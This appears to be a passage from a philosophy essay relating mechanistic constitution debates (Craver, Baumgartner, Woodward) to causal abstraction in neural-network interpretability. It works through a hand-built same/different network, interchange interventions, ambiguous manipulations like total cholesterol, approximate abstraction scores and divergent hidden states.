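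An experiment can be decisive if we also assume, as Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel do in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, that every change in a whole is realised, at each lower level, by a simultaneous change in at least one constituent. Suppose an engineer changes the gain of one transistor in an amplifier, and the amplifier's overall gain changes at the same moment, while nothing else at the transistor's level changes. Some constituent at that level must have changed, and only the transistor's gain did, so it is a constituent of the overall gain. The experiment is fat-handed across levels but affects only one variable at each level. It identifies the constituent, provided we already accept that the whole has constituents at that level.

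### Components as causal intermediates

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, describes Woodward's theory, Craver's criterion and the arguments against causation between levels as an apparently inconsistent triad. Romero keeps all three by interpreting the experiments as fat-handed, meaning that they affect the whole and the part together. On this reading, the relation between the whole and the part is not causal.

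Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, agrees that top-down interventions are unlikely to be ideal and argues for a broader notion of intervention. Under that notion, an important subset of the relations between levels is causal. Harinen calls the resulting account "causal inbetweenness". It replaces the two variables for whole and part with three, and treats the component as an intermediate step on the causal path from the mechanism's input to its output.

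Craver, Glennan and Povich developed a similar idea in 2021, treating the whole as a process with an input and an output. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something taps it on the head. The tap is the input, the backward movement is the output, and a sensory neuron called ALML fires in between. In a top-down experiment, researchers intervene on the tap, which affects ALML through an ordinary causal chain. Baumgartner and Gebharter did not consider this structure in their proof. In it, no one intervenes on a whole with respect to its own parts.

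To show that a component is constitutively relevant, Craver and colleagues require matched interlevel experiments. Four results are jointly sufficient:

1. When researchers supply the input but inhibit the component, the output changes or fails to occur.
2. When they stimulate the component, the output occurs.
3. When they supply the input and the output occurs, they also detect activity in the component.
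4. The activity in the stimulation and inhibition experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range of values, as the activity they detect when they supply the input.

Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill it, but brushing the head cannot kill it because the firing rate doesn't reach the range that affects survival. The matching requirement excludes cases like this, where the two effects involve different ranges of the same variable.

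Craver and colleagues hold that experiments of this kind work because constitutive relevance is causal betweenness. A component contributes to a process if the input helps produce the component's activity and that activity helps produce the output. They allow that some components will fail the tests. Removing one kidney may not change the concentration of the blood, because the other compensates. A bicycle's bottom bracket is the part of the frame that holds the pedal spindle. It is necessary for riding, but pedalling does not change it and nobody can stimulate it to make the bicycle move.

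### Whether constitution survives the change

In a 2025 article in the journal *Ergo*, Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new account cannot do what the old one was meant to do. Tapping the worm changes the input, but it does not change the relation between input and output, which the new account treats as the whole. Changing that relation would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. The experiments therefore test only for ordinary causal links, and constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. Also, the four results are sufficient but not necessary for constitution, so a part that fails the tests might still be a constituent. Craver used mutual manipulability to exclude changes in blood flow, but researchers can't use the new tests to do so.

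They also object that "causally between" could mean three things. If it means only that the component is on a causal path from input to output, two of the three experiments are enough to establish this, and the matching requirement is unnecessary. If it means that influence travels from the input through the component to the output, even all four results together are not enough. Baumgartner and Casini show this with a system in which the component responds to the input only under background condition 3 and affects the output only under background conditions 1 and 2.

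| Experiment | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the input and inhibit the component | 1 | The component is already on, whatever the input. Switching it off switches off the output. |
| Stimulate the component | 2 | Switching the component on switches on the output. |
| Supply the input and observe | 3 | The input switches on the component, but produces the output by another route. |

The component passes every test, although the input never affects the output through it. A researcher can avoid this mistake by keeping the background constant, blocking the other route and checking whether the input still affects the output. For a network, the background could be the rest of the input, so a researcher who tests a unit with different inputs in each experiment could make the same mistake.

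The third possible meaning would include the bicycle bracket, because it would count anything that either lies on the path or affects how the path works. But gravity and moderate temperatures also affect how pedalling moves a bicycle, so they would be constituents too. We could exclude them by requiring constituents to be parts of the bicycle, but this would bring back the whole object that Craver and colleagues had removed from the account.

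Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the matched experiments remove the incoherence but reduce constitution to causal mediation, the transmission of an effect through an intermediate variable. Şerban examines classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical signal of a nerve cell, and finds that they establish causal mediation without requiring any further constitutive relation. Baumgartner and Casini count the loss of a separate relation against the new account, but Şerban thinks mechanistic explanation does not need one, because its power comes from skilful investigation of complex causal structures.

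### A component of the network

The unit h₁ in the hand-built network passes all the matched tests. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), holding h₁ at 0 instead of 1 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), setting h₁ to 1 changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The value 1 meets the matching requirement because h₁ has that value in the ordinary run on (1, 0, 1, 1). The value 50 would not, since no input of 0s and 1s produces it.

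The accounts describe h₁ differently:

| Account | What h₁ is |
|---|---|
| Leuridan | A cause and an effect of the network's behaviour, if each can be used to change the other |
| Baumgartner and Gebharter | A constituent, if it meets both mutual manipulability and fat-handedness |
| Romero | A constituent that neither causes the whole's behaviour nor results from it |
| Harinen | A causal intermediate between the items and the answer |
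| Craver and colleagues | A constituent of the process, because it is causally between the items and the answer |
| Baumgartner and Casini | A cause of the answer, and a constituent of P |
| Şerban | A causal intermediate, with no further constitutive role |

The network's weights resemble the bicycle bracket. Changing the weight from h₁ to the output could change the answer, but the items do not affect it. Craver and colleagues could call the weight a component that their tests cannot detect. On the No De-Coupling theory, the weight is not a constituent, because the causes of the network's behaviour on a given run do not affect it.

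On Baumgartner and Casini's account, h₁ can be both a cause and a constituent. It affects the answer at a later stage of the computation, and together with h₂ it constitutes P at a single stage. Anything that changes P must change h₁ or h₂, and neither is redundant, because setting either one alone can change P without affecting the other. Biologists could support such a claim only by induction, but here it follows from the alignment map.

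The matched experiments would not reveal this difference. If setting h₁ and h₂ counts as setting P, then P passes the same tests as h₁. The items affect P, and either preventing P from being "different" or making it "different" can change the answer. Both P and h₁ would therefore appear to lie between the items and the answer, but the tests would not show that one is made of the other.

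## How causal abstraction relates two levels of description

Causal abstraction distinguishes the relation between h₁ and P from the relation between h₁ and the answer. Causal arrows run only within a model, from one activation to a later one or from P to the answer, so none runs from h₁ to P. The alignment map connects the two models, and it must meet a condition for the simpler model to count as faithful to the detailed one.

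### The consistency equation

Geiger and colleagues write the condition as a single equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the three-comparison procedure. (In the exclusion argument H stood for the pair of activations (h₁, h₂). From here on the pair appears in full.)
- i is an intervention on L, and L_i is the network after that intervention.
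- Run(L_i) is the list of values that all the variables in L_i take when we work forward from the inputs.
- τ (tau) is the alignment map. It turns a full list of low-level values into a full list of high-level values.
- ω (omega) turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one, so H_ω(i) is the procedure after the corresponding intervention.

There are two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention, apply it to the procedure and run that. If both give the same result for every intervention that ω covers, H is an **exact transformation** of L. Both maps may be undefined for some low-level states or interventions, but every high-level state and intervention under consideration needs at least one low-level counterpart. If one intervention extends another by setting further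 variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations for probabilistic models in 2017. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that the definition is too permissive. Suppose two models are unrelated, each has one fixed set of background conditions, and we allow no interventions on either. If τ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other is actually in, the equation holds. It also holds in the opposite direction, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other.

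Another of their examples shows that the equation can hold between a model with a causal arrow and a model without one. Both models have the variables X₁ and X₂, each with the value 0 or 1. In the first model, X₁ causes X₂, which copies its value. In the second, the two variables are independent. We allow only interventions on X₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set X₁ to 0" with "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, the equation holds in both directions.

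Beckers and Halpern deal with the unrelated models by requiring the relation to hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions, and with the missing arrow by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention then corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly the states compatible with the high-level one. When τ leaves both variables unchanged, setting X₁ to 0 in the low-level model can therefore correspond only to setting X₁ to 0 in the high-level model, and the two models give different results for X₂.

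Their most demanding notion, **constructive abstraction**, fits the hand-built network. We sort the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and may add a group for variables that the high-level model ignores. Each high-level variable has its own map, which gives its value from the values in its group. Together these maps determine τ, and they determine ω for interventions that set whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation holds under this τ and ω.

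This requirement rules out some summaries that seem natural. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Total cholesterol has this problem as a cause of heart disease, because two patients can have the same total with opposite proportions of the protective and harmful kinds. A model that contains only the total therefore cannot match the effects of every change to the components.

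In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find no unified formalism for causal abstraction and no consensus about which notion suits which situation. They add a stricter notion, which requires each mechanism in the high-level model, and not just the result of each intervention, to match some arrangement of low-level mechanisms.

### The thirteen-variable network in numbers

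The hand-built network has thirteen variables: the four items, two layers of four units, and a last unit with activation o. The first layer compares the items within each pair. As before, h₁ is max(0, w − x) and h₂ is max(0, x − w), and h₃ and h₄ do the same for y and z.

The second layer compares the results for the two pairs:

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

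g₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The last unit combines them:

o = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The answer is "yes" if o is 0 and "no" if it is positive. Four inputs illustrate the possible combinations of matching and differing pairs:

| Items | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | Total before the last ReLU | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
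| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The network needs the minus signs in the last step. With weights of +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98 instead of −1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no" for (1, 0, 0, 1).

If the items can only be 0 or 1, g₁ + g₂ is enough. The other two terms matter when mismatches vary in size. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper, includes a larger version of the network in which the items are three shapes, each represented by two arbitrary numbers. If both pairs of shapes are mismatched, but by different amounts, the equivalent of g₁ + g₂ is positive, and the subtraction brings the total back below zero.

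To show that the three-comparison procedure is a constructive abstraction of the thirteen-variable network, we assign h₁ and h₂ to P, h₃ and h₄ to Q, and o to the answer R. Each item corresponds to itself, and we leave the second layer unassigned. The map for P is still "same if equal", and the map for Q works the same way.

For the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches, the second does not, and the answer is "no". For the source input (0, 1, 1, 1), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. Copying these two values into the base run changes the first layer from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0). The second layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), the total is −1.98 and o is 0. In the high-level description, this result translates to "different" for P, "different" for Q and the answer "yes".

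For the other route, we first translate the swap into "set P to 'different'" in the procedure, with the items still at (0, 0, 1, 0). Q is "different" because y and z differ. P and Q now agree, so R is "yes". The two routes give the same value for every variable in the procedure.

A source input with first pair (1, 0) would have supplied the activations (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). The network's answer would still have been "yes", and ω would have translated the swap into the same high-level intervention. The table covers every possible swap, because h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ can each only be 0 or 1 after a swap, and the second layer depends only on those two sums. For the larger network, Geiger and colleagues checked the equation by computer. The check covered 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps from one source and 531,441 swaps from two sources at once.

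The map for P must be undefined for some activations. If a researcher sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1, the rule "same if equal" would label the state "same", but the network treats it as a mismatch. If the second pair matches, the total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network answers "no" where the procedure would answer "yes". No input produces this state, because w − x and x − w cannot both be positive. Geiger and colleagues therefore define the maps only for states that some input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a map that covers every state. The equation describes only how the network behaves under swaps between real inputs, not how it behaves when someone sets its activations to arbitrary numbers.

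We can also reach the procedure from the network in three steps. First we drop the second layer and let the first layer determine o directly. Then we merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and h₃ and h₄ into another, each with pairs of numbers as values. Finally we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different". Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind breaks down into these three operations. They connect merging values with Yablo's pigeon, since merging replaces crimson and scarlet with red.

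### Changing the variables before grouping them

Trained networks seldom have a separate group of units for each variable. When researchers trained a network on the paired-relations task, they could not find groups of units that served as P and Q. They did find the procedure after rotating the hidden state, which means describing the same activations with a new set of axes.

A change of description like this is called a **translation**. It matches states of the old variables one-to-one with states of the new ones, so it loses no information. H is an **abstraction-under-translation** of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm. The definition is relative to a class of permitted translations, such as rotations. If every translation is permitted, the definition is far too easy to satisfy.

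A small example from the journal paper shows what a rotation does. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and a model outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

u₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

u₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

When both inputs are 1, the hidden state is (1.28, 0.60). Neither unit holds x₁ or x₂ alone, but rotating the state back by 20 degrees recovers both. To change the model's internal copy of x₁ to 0 and leave its copy of x₂ at 1, a researcher has to change both units, setting the hidden state to (0.34, 0.94). Changing only u₁ to 0.34 would leave the two copies at about 0.12 and 0.68, values that neither copy ever takes.

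An ordinary intervention that replaces one unit's function with a constant therefore cannot target the copy of x₁. Geiger and colleagues use a broader operation, the **interventional**, which turns a model's existing functions into new ones. The new functions may depend on the old, so the operation can change one rotated quantity and preserve the other. They consider only sets of interventionals that combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable overrides the first.

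### What kind of relation the map is

The formalism allows τ to be read as a statement of what P consists of, but doesn't require that reading. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) use an alignment to represent the view that a person's race consists of social and natural attributes such as ancestry, appearance and social position. But they point out that an alignment can represent any metaphysical relation between attributes that necessarily vary together, so the same equation could also represent a logical relation or the relation between a colour and its shades.

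Comparing constructive abstraction with the four marks of constitution shows how much it leaves open:

| Mark of constitution | Does constructive abstraction require it? |
|---|---|
| Supervenience | Yes. Wherever the map is defined, P cannot change unless its group of activations does. |
| Non-causal dependence | Yes, in that no causal arrow joins the two models. |
| Overlap in space and time | No. The variables need not have locations, and the definition does not mention time. |
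| Non-redundancy | No. A group may include a unit that makes no difference to anything. |

For example, we could add a unit to the first layer of the hand-built network, give it no connections to later units and put it in P's group. The map for P could ignore the unit, and the equation would still hold. Baumgartner and Casini would not count this unit as a constituent, because their theory requires the smallest set of parts that stays coupled to the whole.

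One could instead treat the map as only a change of vocabulary. This suits one-to-one translations, which Geiger and colleagues describe as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up. It suits constructive abstraction less well, because "different" could mean that the activations were either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Another of their examples shows that even a one-to-one translation can change what seems to cause what.

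In this example, a circuit solves the paired-relations task with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four items in one step. The output copies D₂, and D₁ affects nothing. We can translate these variables into P and Q by setting P equal to D₁ and setting Q to "same" whenever D₁ and D₂ agree, with "yes" counting as "same". This translation is one-to-one, and the translated model is exactly the three-comparison procedure, in which P is a cause of the answer.

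In the original circuit, though, changing D₁ doesn't change the answer. To set P to "same", a researcher has to fix D₁ at "same" and also rewire D₂ so that it checks only whether y and z match. The effect on the answer comes mostly from the rewiring. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that such a circuit does not really implement the procedure, but they are inclined to accept that it does in a minimal sense, because a researcher can still use the map to control the circuit completely in the procedure's terms. They think the problem is that a true claim of implementation may explain very little, especially about how the system will treat new inputs.

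The remaining possibility, that the map is a presupposition, best describes how researchers use it. In the journal paper, Geiger and colleagues assign values to the intermediate units "by stipulation". They run the network and the procedure on the same input and label the activations in P's group with the value that P takes. The labelling fails immediately if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of P. If it succeeds, they test whether the equation holds for swaps. A map can therefore turn out to be wrong. Mossé and colleagues make the same point about race, arguing that if its effects differed greatly from those of its supposed constituents, we would suspect that the alignment was misspecified.

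The test covers only causal consistency, however. It can show that a proposed grouping is a bad summary of the network's causal structure, but it can't show whether a grouping that passes represents constitution, a logical relation or a convenient definition. This matters little for P, which we defined as a function of h₁ and h₂, but it matters more for concepts that existed before anyone looked inside the network. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that an ambiguous concept lacks a map to finer-grained variables because language users have never decided on one, and not only because of ignorance. A researcher who supplies a map for such a concept is partly making that decision for them.

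### Keeping the levels in separate models

To apply Baumgartner's exclusion argument, we would have to change P while holding h₁ and h₂ fixed and see whether the output changes. In causal abstraction, no model contains both P and those activations, so this is not an intervention in either model. We can change P while holding Q fixed in the procedure, or change h₁ while holding h₂ fixed in the network.

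Mossé and colleagues develop this answer for a parallel problem about discrimination. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. The usual conclusion is that race affected the callbacks. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that if names partly constitute race, nobody can intervene on one and leave the other alone, so a causal model cannot contain both. Mossé and colleagues reply that no single model needs to contain both, because race belongs in a high-level model and names in a low-level one. Each model needs to allow separate interventions only on its own variables. With two levels of description, we should expect that a change in names can also be a change in race. The chapter *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* instead puts mental and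 physical events in a single model.

Separating the models would not by itself satisfy Baumgartner, because defining interventions relative to a model seemed to allow obvious mistakes, such as concluding that the town's fountains cause drownings. The consistency equation rules out these mistakes. Suppose a high-level model contains only the fountains and the drownings, with an arrow from the first to the second, and a low-level model also contains the weather and the swimmers. If we turn on the fountains on a cold day in the low-level model, nobody swims and nobody drowns. The high-level model predicts drownings, so the two routes give different results and the model fails as an abstraction. In the hand-built network, P passes the same check for every swap.

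In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) again defends interventions that change an upper-level variable together with its realisers, as IV* allows. In causal abstraction, every high-level intervention that ω covers is the translation of some low-level one, so the two levels likewise change together.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) argues that the exclusion problem is not a real problem. It treats supervenience as simply one variable being a function of others, so the problem would appear in any system with levels of abstraction. When a video plays on a computer, we can ask whether the chips' activity or the video-player program caused the picture, and few people think the two answers conflict. On this view, the only empirical question is whether the high-level variables determine the outcome as the high-level model specifies,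 and the abstraction fails if they don't.

The opposing view is that the formalism only leaves the problem unstated. Kim's question was whether P contributes anything once h₁, h₂ and the rest of the hidden state have fixed the output. The formalism cannot express this question because it never puts P and the activations in one model. The consistency equation cannot answer it indirectly either, because it would hold just as well if P were an epiphenomenon. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) puts the worry in terms of description, saying that a macroscale description seems unnecessary if the microscale can account for every effect of the macroscale. It replies that macroscales reduce uncertainty in causal relationships, because many microstates realise one macrostate. This reply concerns the strength of causal relationships, which the consistency equation does not measure.

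Which verdict is right depends on whether causal claims are always relative to a model, and the mathematics is compatible with either answer. If they are, we can say that P causes the answer in the procedure and that h₁ and h₂ cause the output in the network. The equation shows that these claims are consistent, and there is no further fact about which is the real cause. Gebharter and Sekatskaya's argument shows that the claims still conflict under Woodward's original definition of an intervention, even if P and the activations never appear in the same set of variables.

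The case for dissolving the problem is also stronger for constructive abstraction than for abstraction-under-translation. In a constructive abstraction, setting P means setting only its group of activations. If that changes the answer, those activations must themselves affect the output, as h₁ and h₂ do. Under a translation, setting P may also rewrite functions elsewhere in the system. P can then count as a cause even though the variable that records its value has no effects, as in the circuit with the idle D₁.

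## What it means to intervene on a high-level variable

To set P to "different", a researcher must give h₁ and h₂ a pair of values that the alignment map assigns to "different". Usually more than one pair qualifies, and the instruction doesn't specify which to use. If the answer depends on which pair is used, setting P has no single effect. Medical researchers face the same difficulty in setting a patient's total cholesterol.

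### Ambiguous manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. In their example, which uses invented figures, HDL (the protective kind of cholesterol) and LDL (the harmful kind) can each be high or low. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one is high. The table shows the chance of heart disease under two assumptions, and the chance of another disease that depends on HDL alone.

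| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, if the mix matters | Heart disease, if only the total matters | Other disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% | 90% |

Suppose the mix matters and a doctor brings a patient's total to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is then 10% or 80%, depending on the resulting mix. The rate in the example's population works out to about 48%, so bringing the total to medium could protect or harm the patient.

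About 61% of people who already have a medium total have heart disease, because the harmful mix is more common. That figure is an average over the two mixes, so it doesn't predict the result of either treatment. A randomised trial could be even more misleading. If everyone in the treatment group takes a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL, the trial gives a figure of 10%, and nothing in the data shows that a different drug with the same effect on the total would have given 80%. Spirtes and Scheines would rather report the whole range of possible effects, or "can't tell". They also mention a Bayesian option, which assigns probabilities to the underlying variables.

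*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a trial in which one group's diet keeps total cholesterol at a medium level and the other's keeps it high. The medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease, but the paper denies that this association has a causal interpretation. That seems right about total cholesterol, though the trial would still show the effects of those particular diets.

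### When the details stop mattering

If only the total matters, both medium mixes give a 30% risk, so it makes no difference which one the doctor produces. This suggests that a high-level variable has a well-defined effect on an outcome if, for each of its values, every realiser of that value has the same effect on the outcome.

Whether the condition holds depends on the outcome. Even if only total cholesterol matters for heart disease, setting the total to medium has no definite effect on the other disease, whose probability is 90% with high HDL and 20% with low HDL. The condition also doesn't require us to use the lowest-level variables. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out that many arrangements of atoms can realise the same levels of LDL and HDL. We can ignore the differences between these arrangements if they all have the same effect on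 the heart.

The condition resembles Woodward's test of whether low-level details still matter once the high-level variable's value is fixed. If they don't, he calls them conditionally irrelevant. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), his comments on a book by the philosopher Robert Batterman, adds that both the low-level and the high-level variables must be able to change the outcome in the first place. When the items are 0s and 1s, h₁ and h₂ are conditionally irrelevant to the network's answer, given P.

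Exact irrelevance can conflict with an assumption often made by methods that infer causes from data, that variables are never independent merely because certain numbers happen to balance. Spirtes and Scheines note that this assumption rules out a determinate effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, since the two medium mixes would have to carry exactly the same risk. They modify the assumption to allow for such cases. In the hand-built network, the numbers balance by design, because the second layer gives h₁ and h₂ equal weights.

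Woodward expects most real cases to be matters of degree. The equations of fluid flow require almost no information about molecules, but they do require a value for the fluid's viscosity, which depends on the molecules. The classical theory of dilute gases explains a wide range of behaviour without quantum mechanics, but it fails for specific heats.

### A difference of 1 and a difference of 200

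The thirteen-variable network meets the condition for items of 0 and 1, but not for all numbers. Let a be the size of the difference between w and x, and b the size of the difference between y and z. The total that enters the last ReLU is then

|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and the network answers "no" if this is above zero.

| a | b | Total | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | yes | yes |
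| 199 | 1 | 198 − 198 = 0 | yes | yes |
| 200 | 1 | 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 | no | yes |
| 200 | 0 | 200 − 198 = 2 | no | no |

A difference of 1 and a difference of 200 both realise "different". When the second pair differs by 1, a difference of 1 gives the right answer and a difference of 200 gives the wrong one. Setting P to "different" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol to medium.

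The network goes wrong whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The claim that P and Q together cause the answer is thus true if the items are whole numbers from 0 to 199, but false if they go up to 200. Only the ratio matters, so differences of 0.5 and 0.001 also produce an error. In their journal paper, Geiger and colleagues write the weight 0.99 as 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The limit on the ratio is then (2 − ε)/ε, which is 199 for an ε of 0.01 and 1,999 for an ε of 0.001. No positive ε removes the limit, and an ε of zero is worse because the network would then answer "yes" even when only one pair differs.

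A researcher could easily miss this failure by using only base inputs in which the second pair matches. The total is then 0.01a, so every mismatch in the first pair gives the correct "no", and the researcher would conclude that all the realisers of "different" have the same effect. They do give the same answer on these inputs, but o, the activation of the last unit, is 0.01 for a difference of 1 and 2 for a difference of 200.

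One remedy is to state the range of inputs for which the high-level claim holds. Another is to replace P with a variable that records the size of the difference. The new model would predict the network's errors, much as a model with separate variables for HDL and LDL predicts heart disease. But it would no longer describe the network as checking whether two items are the same, which was the point of the explanation.

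### One act under two descriptions

When a researcher swaps h₁ and h₂ in an interchange intervention, that single action can be described as setting two activations in the network or, using the alignment map, as setting P in the procedure.

Woodward likewise treats a change in a high-level variable and the change in the lower-level state that realises it as a single intervention. His definition of an intervention, IV*, has to exempt the realising state from what the researcher holds fixed. Causal abstraction needs no such exemption because it keeps the two levels in separate models.

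The two approaches also place different requirements on the realisers. The definition of a cause that goes with IV* requires only that *some* intervention on a variable would change the outcome. Total cholesterol meets this requirement even when the mix matters, since raising the total from low to medium by way of LDL takes the risk from 40% to 80%. But it fails the consistency equation, because that has to hold for *every* intervention the translation covers. Woodward later required realisers to have a uniform effect, which is closer to this stricter test and fits awkwardly with his earlier use of total cholesterol as an obvious example of a cause.

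With a swap, the source input determines which realiser the researcher uses, as a choice of diet determines the mix of HDL and LDL. A set of swaps therefore samples the realisers in the proportions the source inputs supply. If the first pair never differs by more than 10 in the source inputs, the experiment can't show what a difference of 200 would do.

Woodward also doubts that a uniform effect is enough to make something a high-level cause. A variable could have a uniform effect and still be scattered across a system so that no high-level procedure could measure or change it. He wants to add a coherence requirement, though he admits he cannot state it precisely. His example is a heat bath, which changes a gas's temperature by acting on all its molecules in a coordinated way. Changing the items changes P in a similarly coordinated way, because the network then sets h₁ and h₂ itself. A swap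 sets them directly, which is more like putting each molecule in place by hand.

### How much variation to tolerate

Researchers who study trained networks seldom find a high-level model that satisfies the consistency equation exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which replaces the yes-or-no condition with a score. To calculate the score, the analyst has to choose:

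- a measure of how similar two high-level outcomes are
- a probability distribution over the interventions to test
- a statistic, such as the average, that turns the results into one number.

The high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction if its score is above a cutoff, which the analyst also picks. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case where the similarity is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

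A high-level model's average error can differ from its error on every individual input. Suppose the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, so we round each number down to a multiple of ten. The low-level sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which we round to 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more and zero otherwise, so no single sum has the average error of 4.5.

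Whether a high-level model counts as a good abstraction can depend on the input distribution and the statistic used to summarise errors. Suppose the items in the thirteen-variable network are whole numbers from 0 to 200, and the researcher chooses base and source inputs at random. A swap of h₁ and h₂ causes an error only if one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1, which happens about once in a million swaps, so the accuracy would be 99.9999%. If instead every source had a first pair of (200, 0) and every base had a second pair that differed by 1, the accuracy would be zero. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative that Beckers and co-authors proposed in 2019, which takes the largest distance instead of an average, so that one bad swap is enough to give the worst possible result.

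The mathematics doesn't determine which of these measures is correct or where the cutoff should be. Woodward also leaves this open, asking for the same effect from all "or almost all" realisers and for dependencies that are right up to an acceptable level of approximation. What is acceptable depends on how people will use the explanation. An average over typical inputs suits predicting typical behaviour, but someone who needs to rule out a rare failure should look at the worst case. An accuracy score provides little evidence about the worst case unless the test includes the inputs that would cause the failure.

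### States the network never reaches

An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces on some input, but it can combine them into a hidden state that no input produces. In the hand-built network, swapping h₁ and h₂ together avoids this, because any first pair can occur with any second pair. But if (h₁, h₂) is (0, 1) in the base and (1, 0) in the source, swapping h₁ alone gives (1, 1), which no input produces and for which the alignment map is undefined.

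Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states **divergent**. They show with a simple case that divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of the state at the disc's right-hand edge with the second coordinate of the state at its top produces a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same thing eventually happens with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

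Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move hidden states from their natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two classes to a hidden state, another rebuilds hidden states from learned features, and the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation and then swaps values along the rotated axes. For each method, they calculated the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the effort needed to reshape one cloud of points into another. The distance between altered and natural states was greater than the baseline distance between sets of natural states.

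Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers' computations. Moving h₁ and h₂ from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) creates a state that no input produces, but their sum is still 1, so the answer cannot change. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim at issue. This change does not undermine the claim that P causes the answer, but it would refute the claim that the network treats equal activations as a match.

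Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. Grant and colleagues build a small circuit with a hidden state of four numbers, which feeds three ReLU units. The circuit assigns an input to class A if any of the three is active. One class B state is (0, 0, 1, 0), and adding the average difference between the classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The intervention appears to work because the circuit now outputs "A", but that output comes entirely from the third unit, which adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two. This unit is inactive for every natural state of either class.

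To check whether the divergence caused the circuit to output "A", Grant and colleagues project the altered state onto the region between the natural A states. The circuit then no longer outputs "A", which they take as confirmation. The check is weaker than it looks, because the projected state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the midpoint of the two natural A states, and no input produces it either.

A divergent state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In a larger version of the circuit, the same altered state gives "A" in some contexts but a third class, "C", in others, even though no natural state would give "C" there. Nobody could test every context to rule out such effects.

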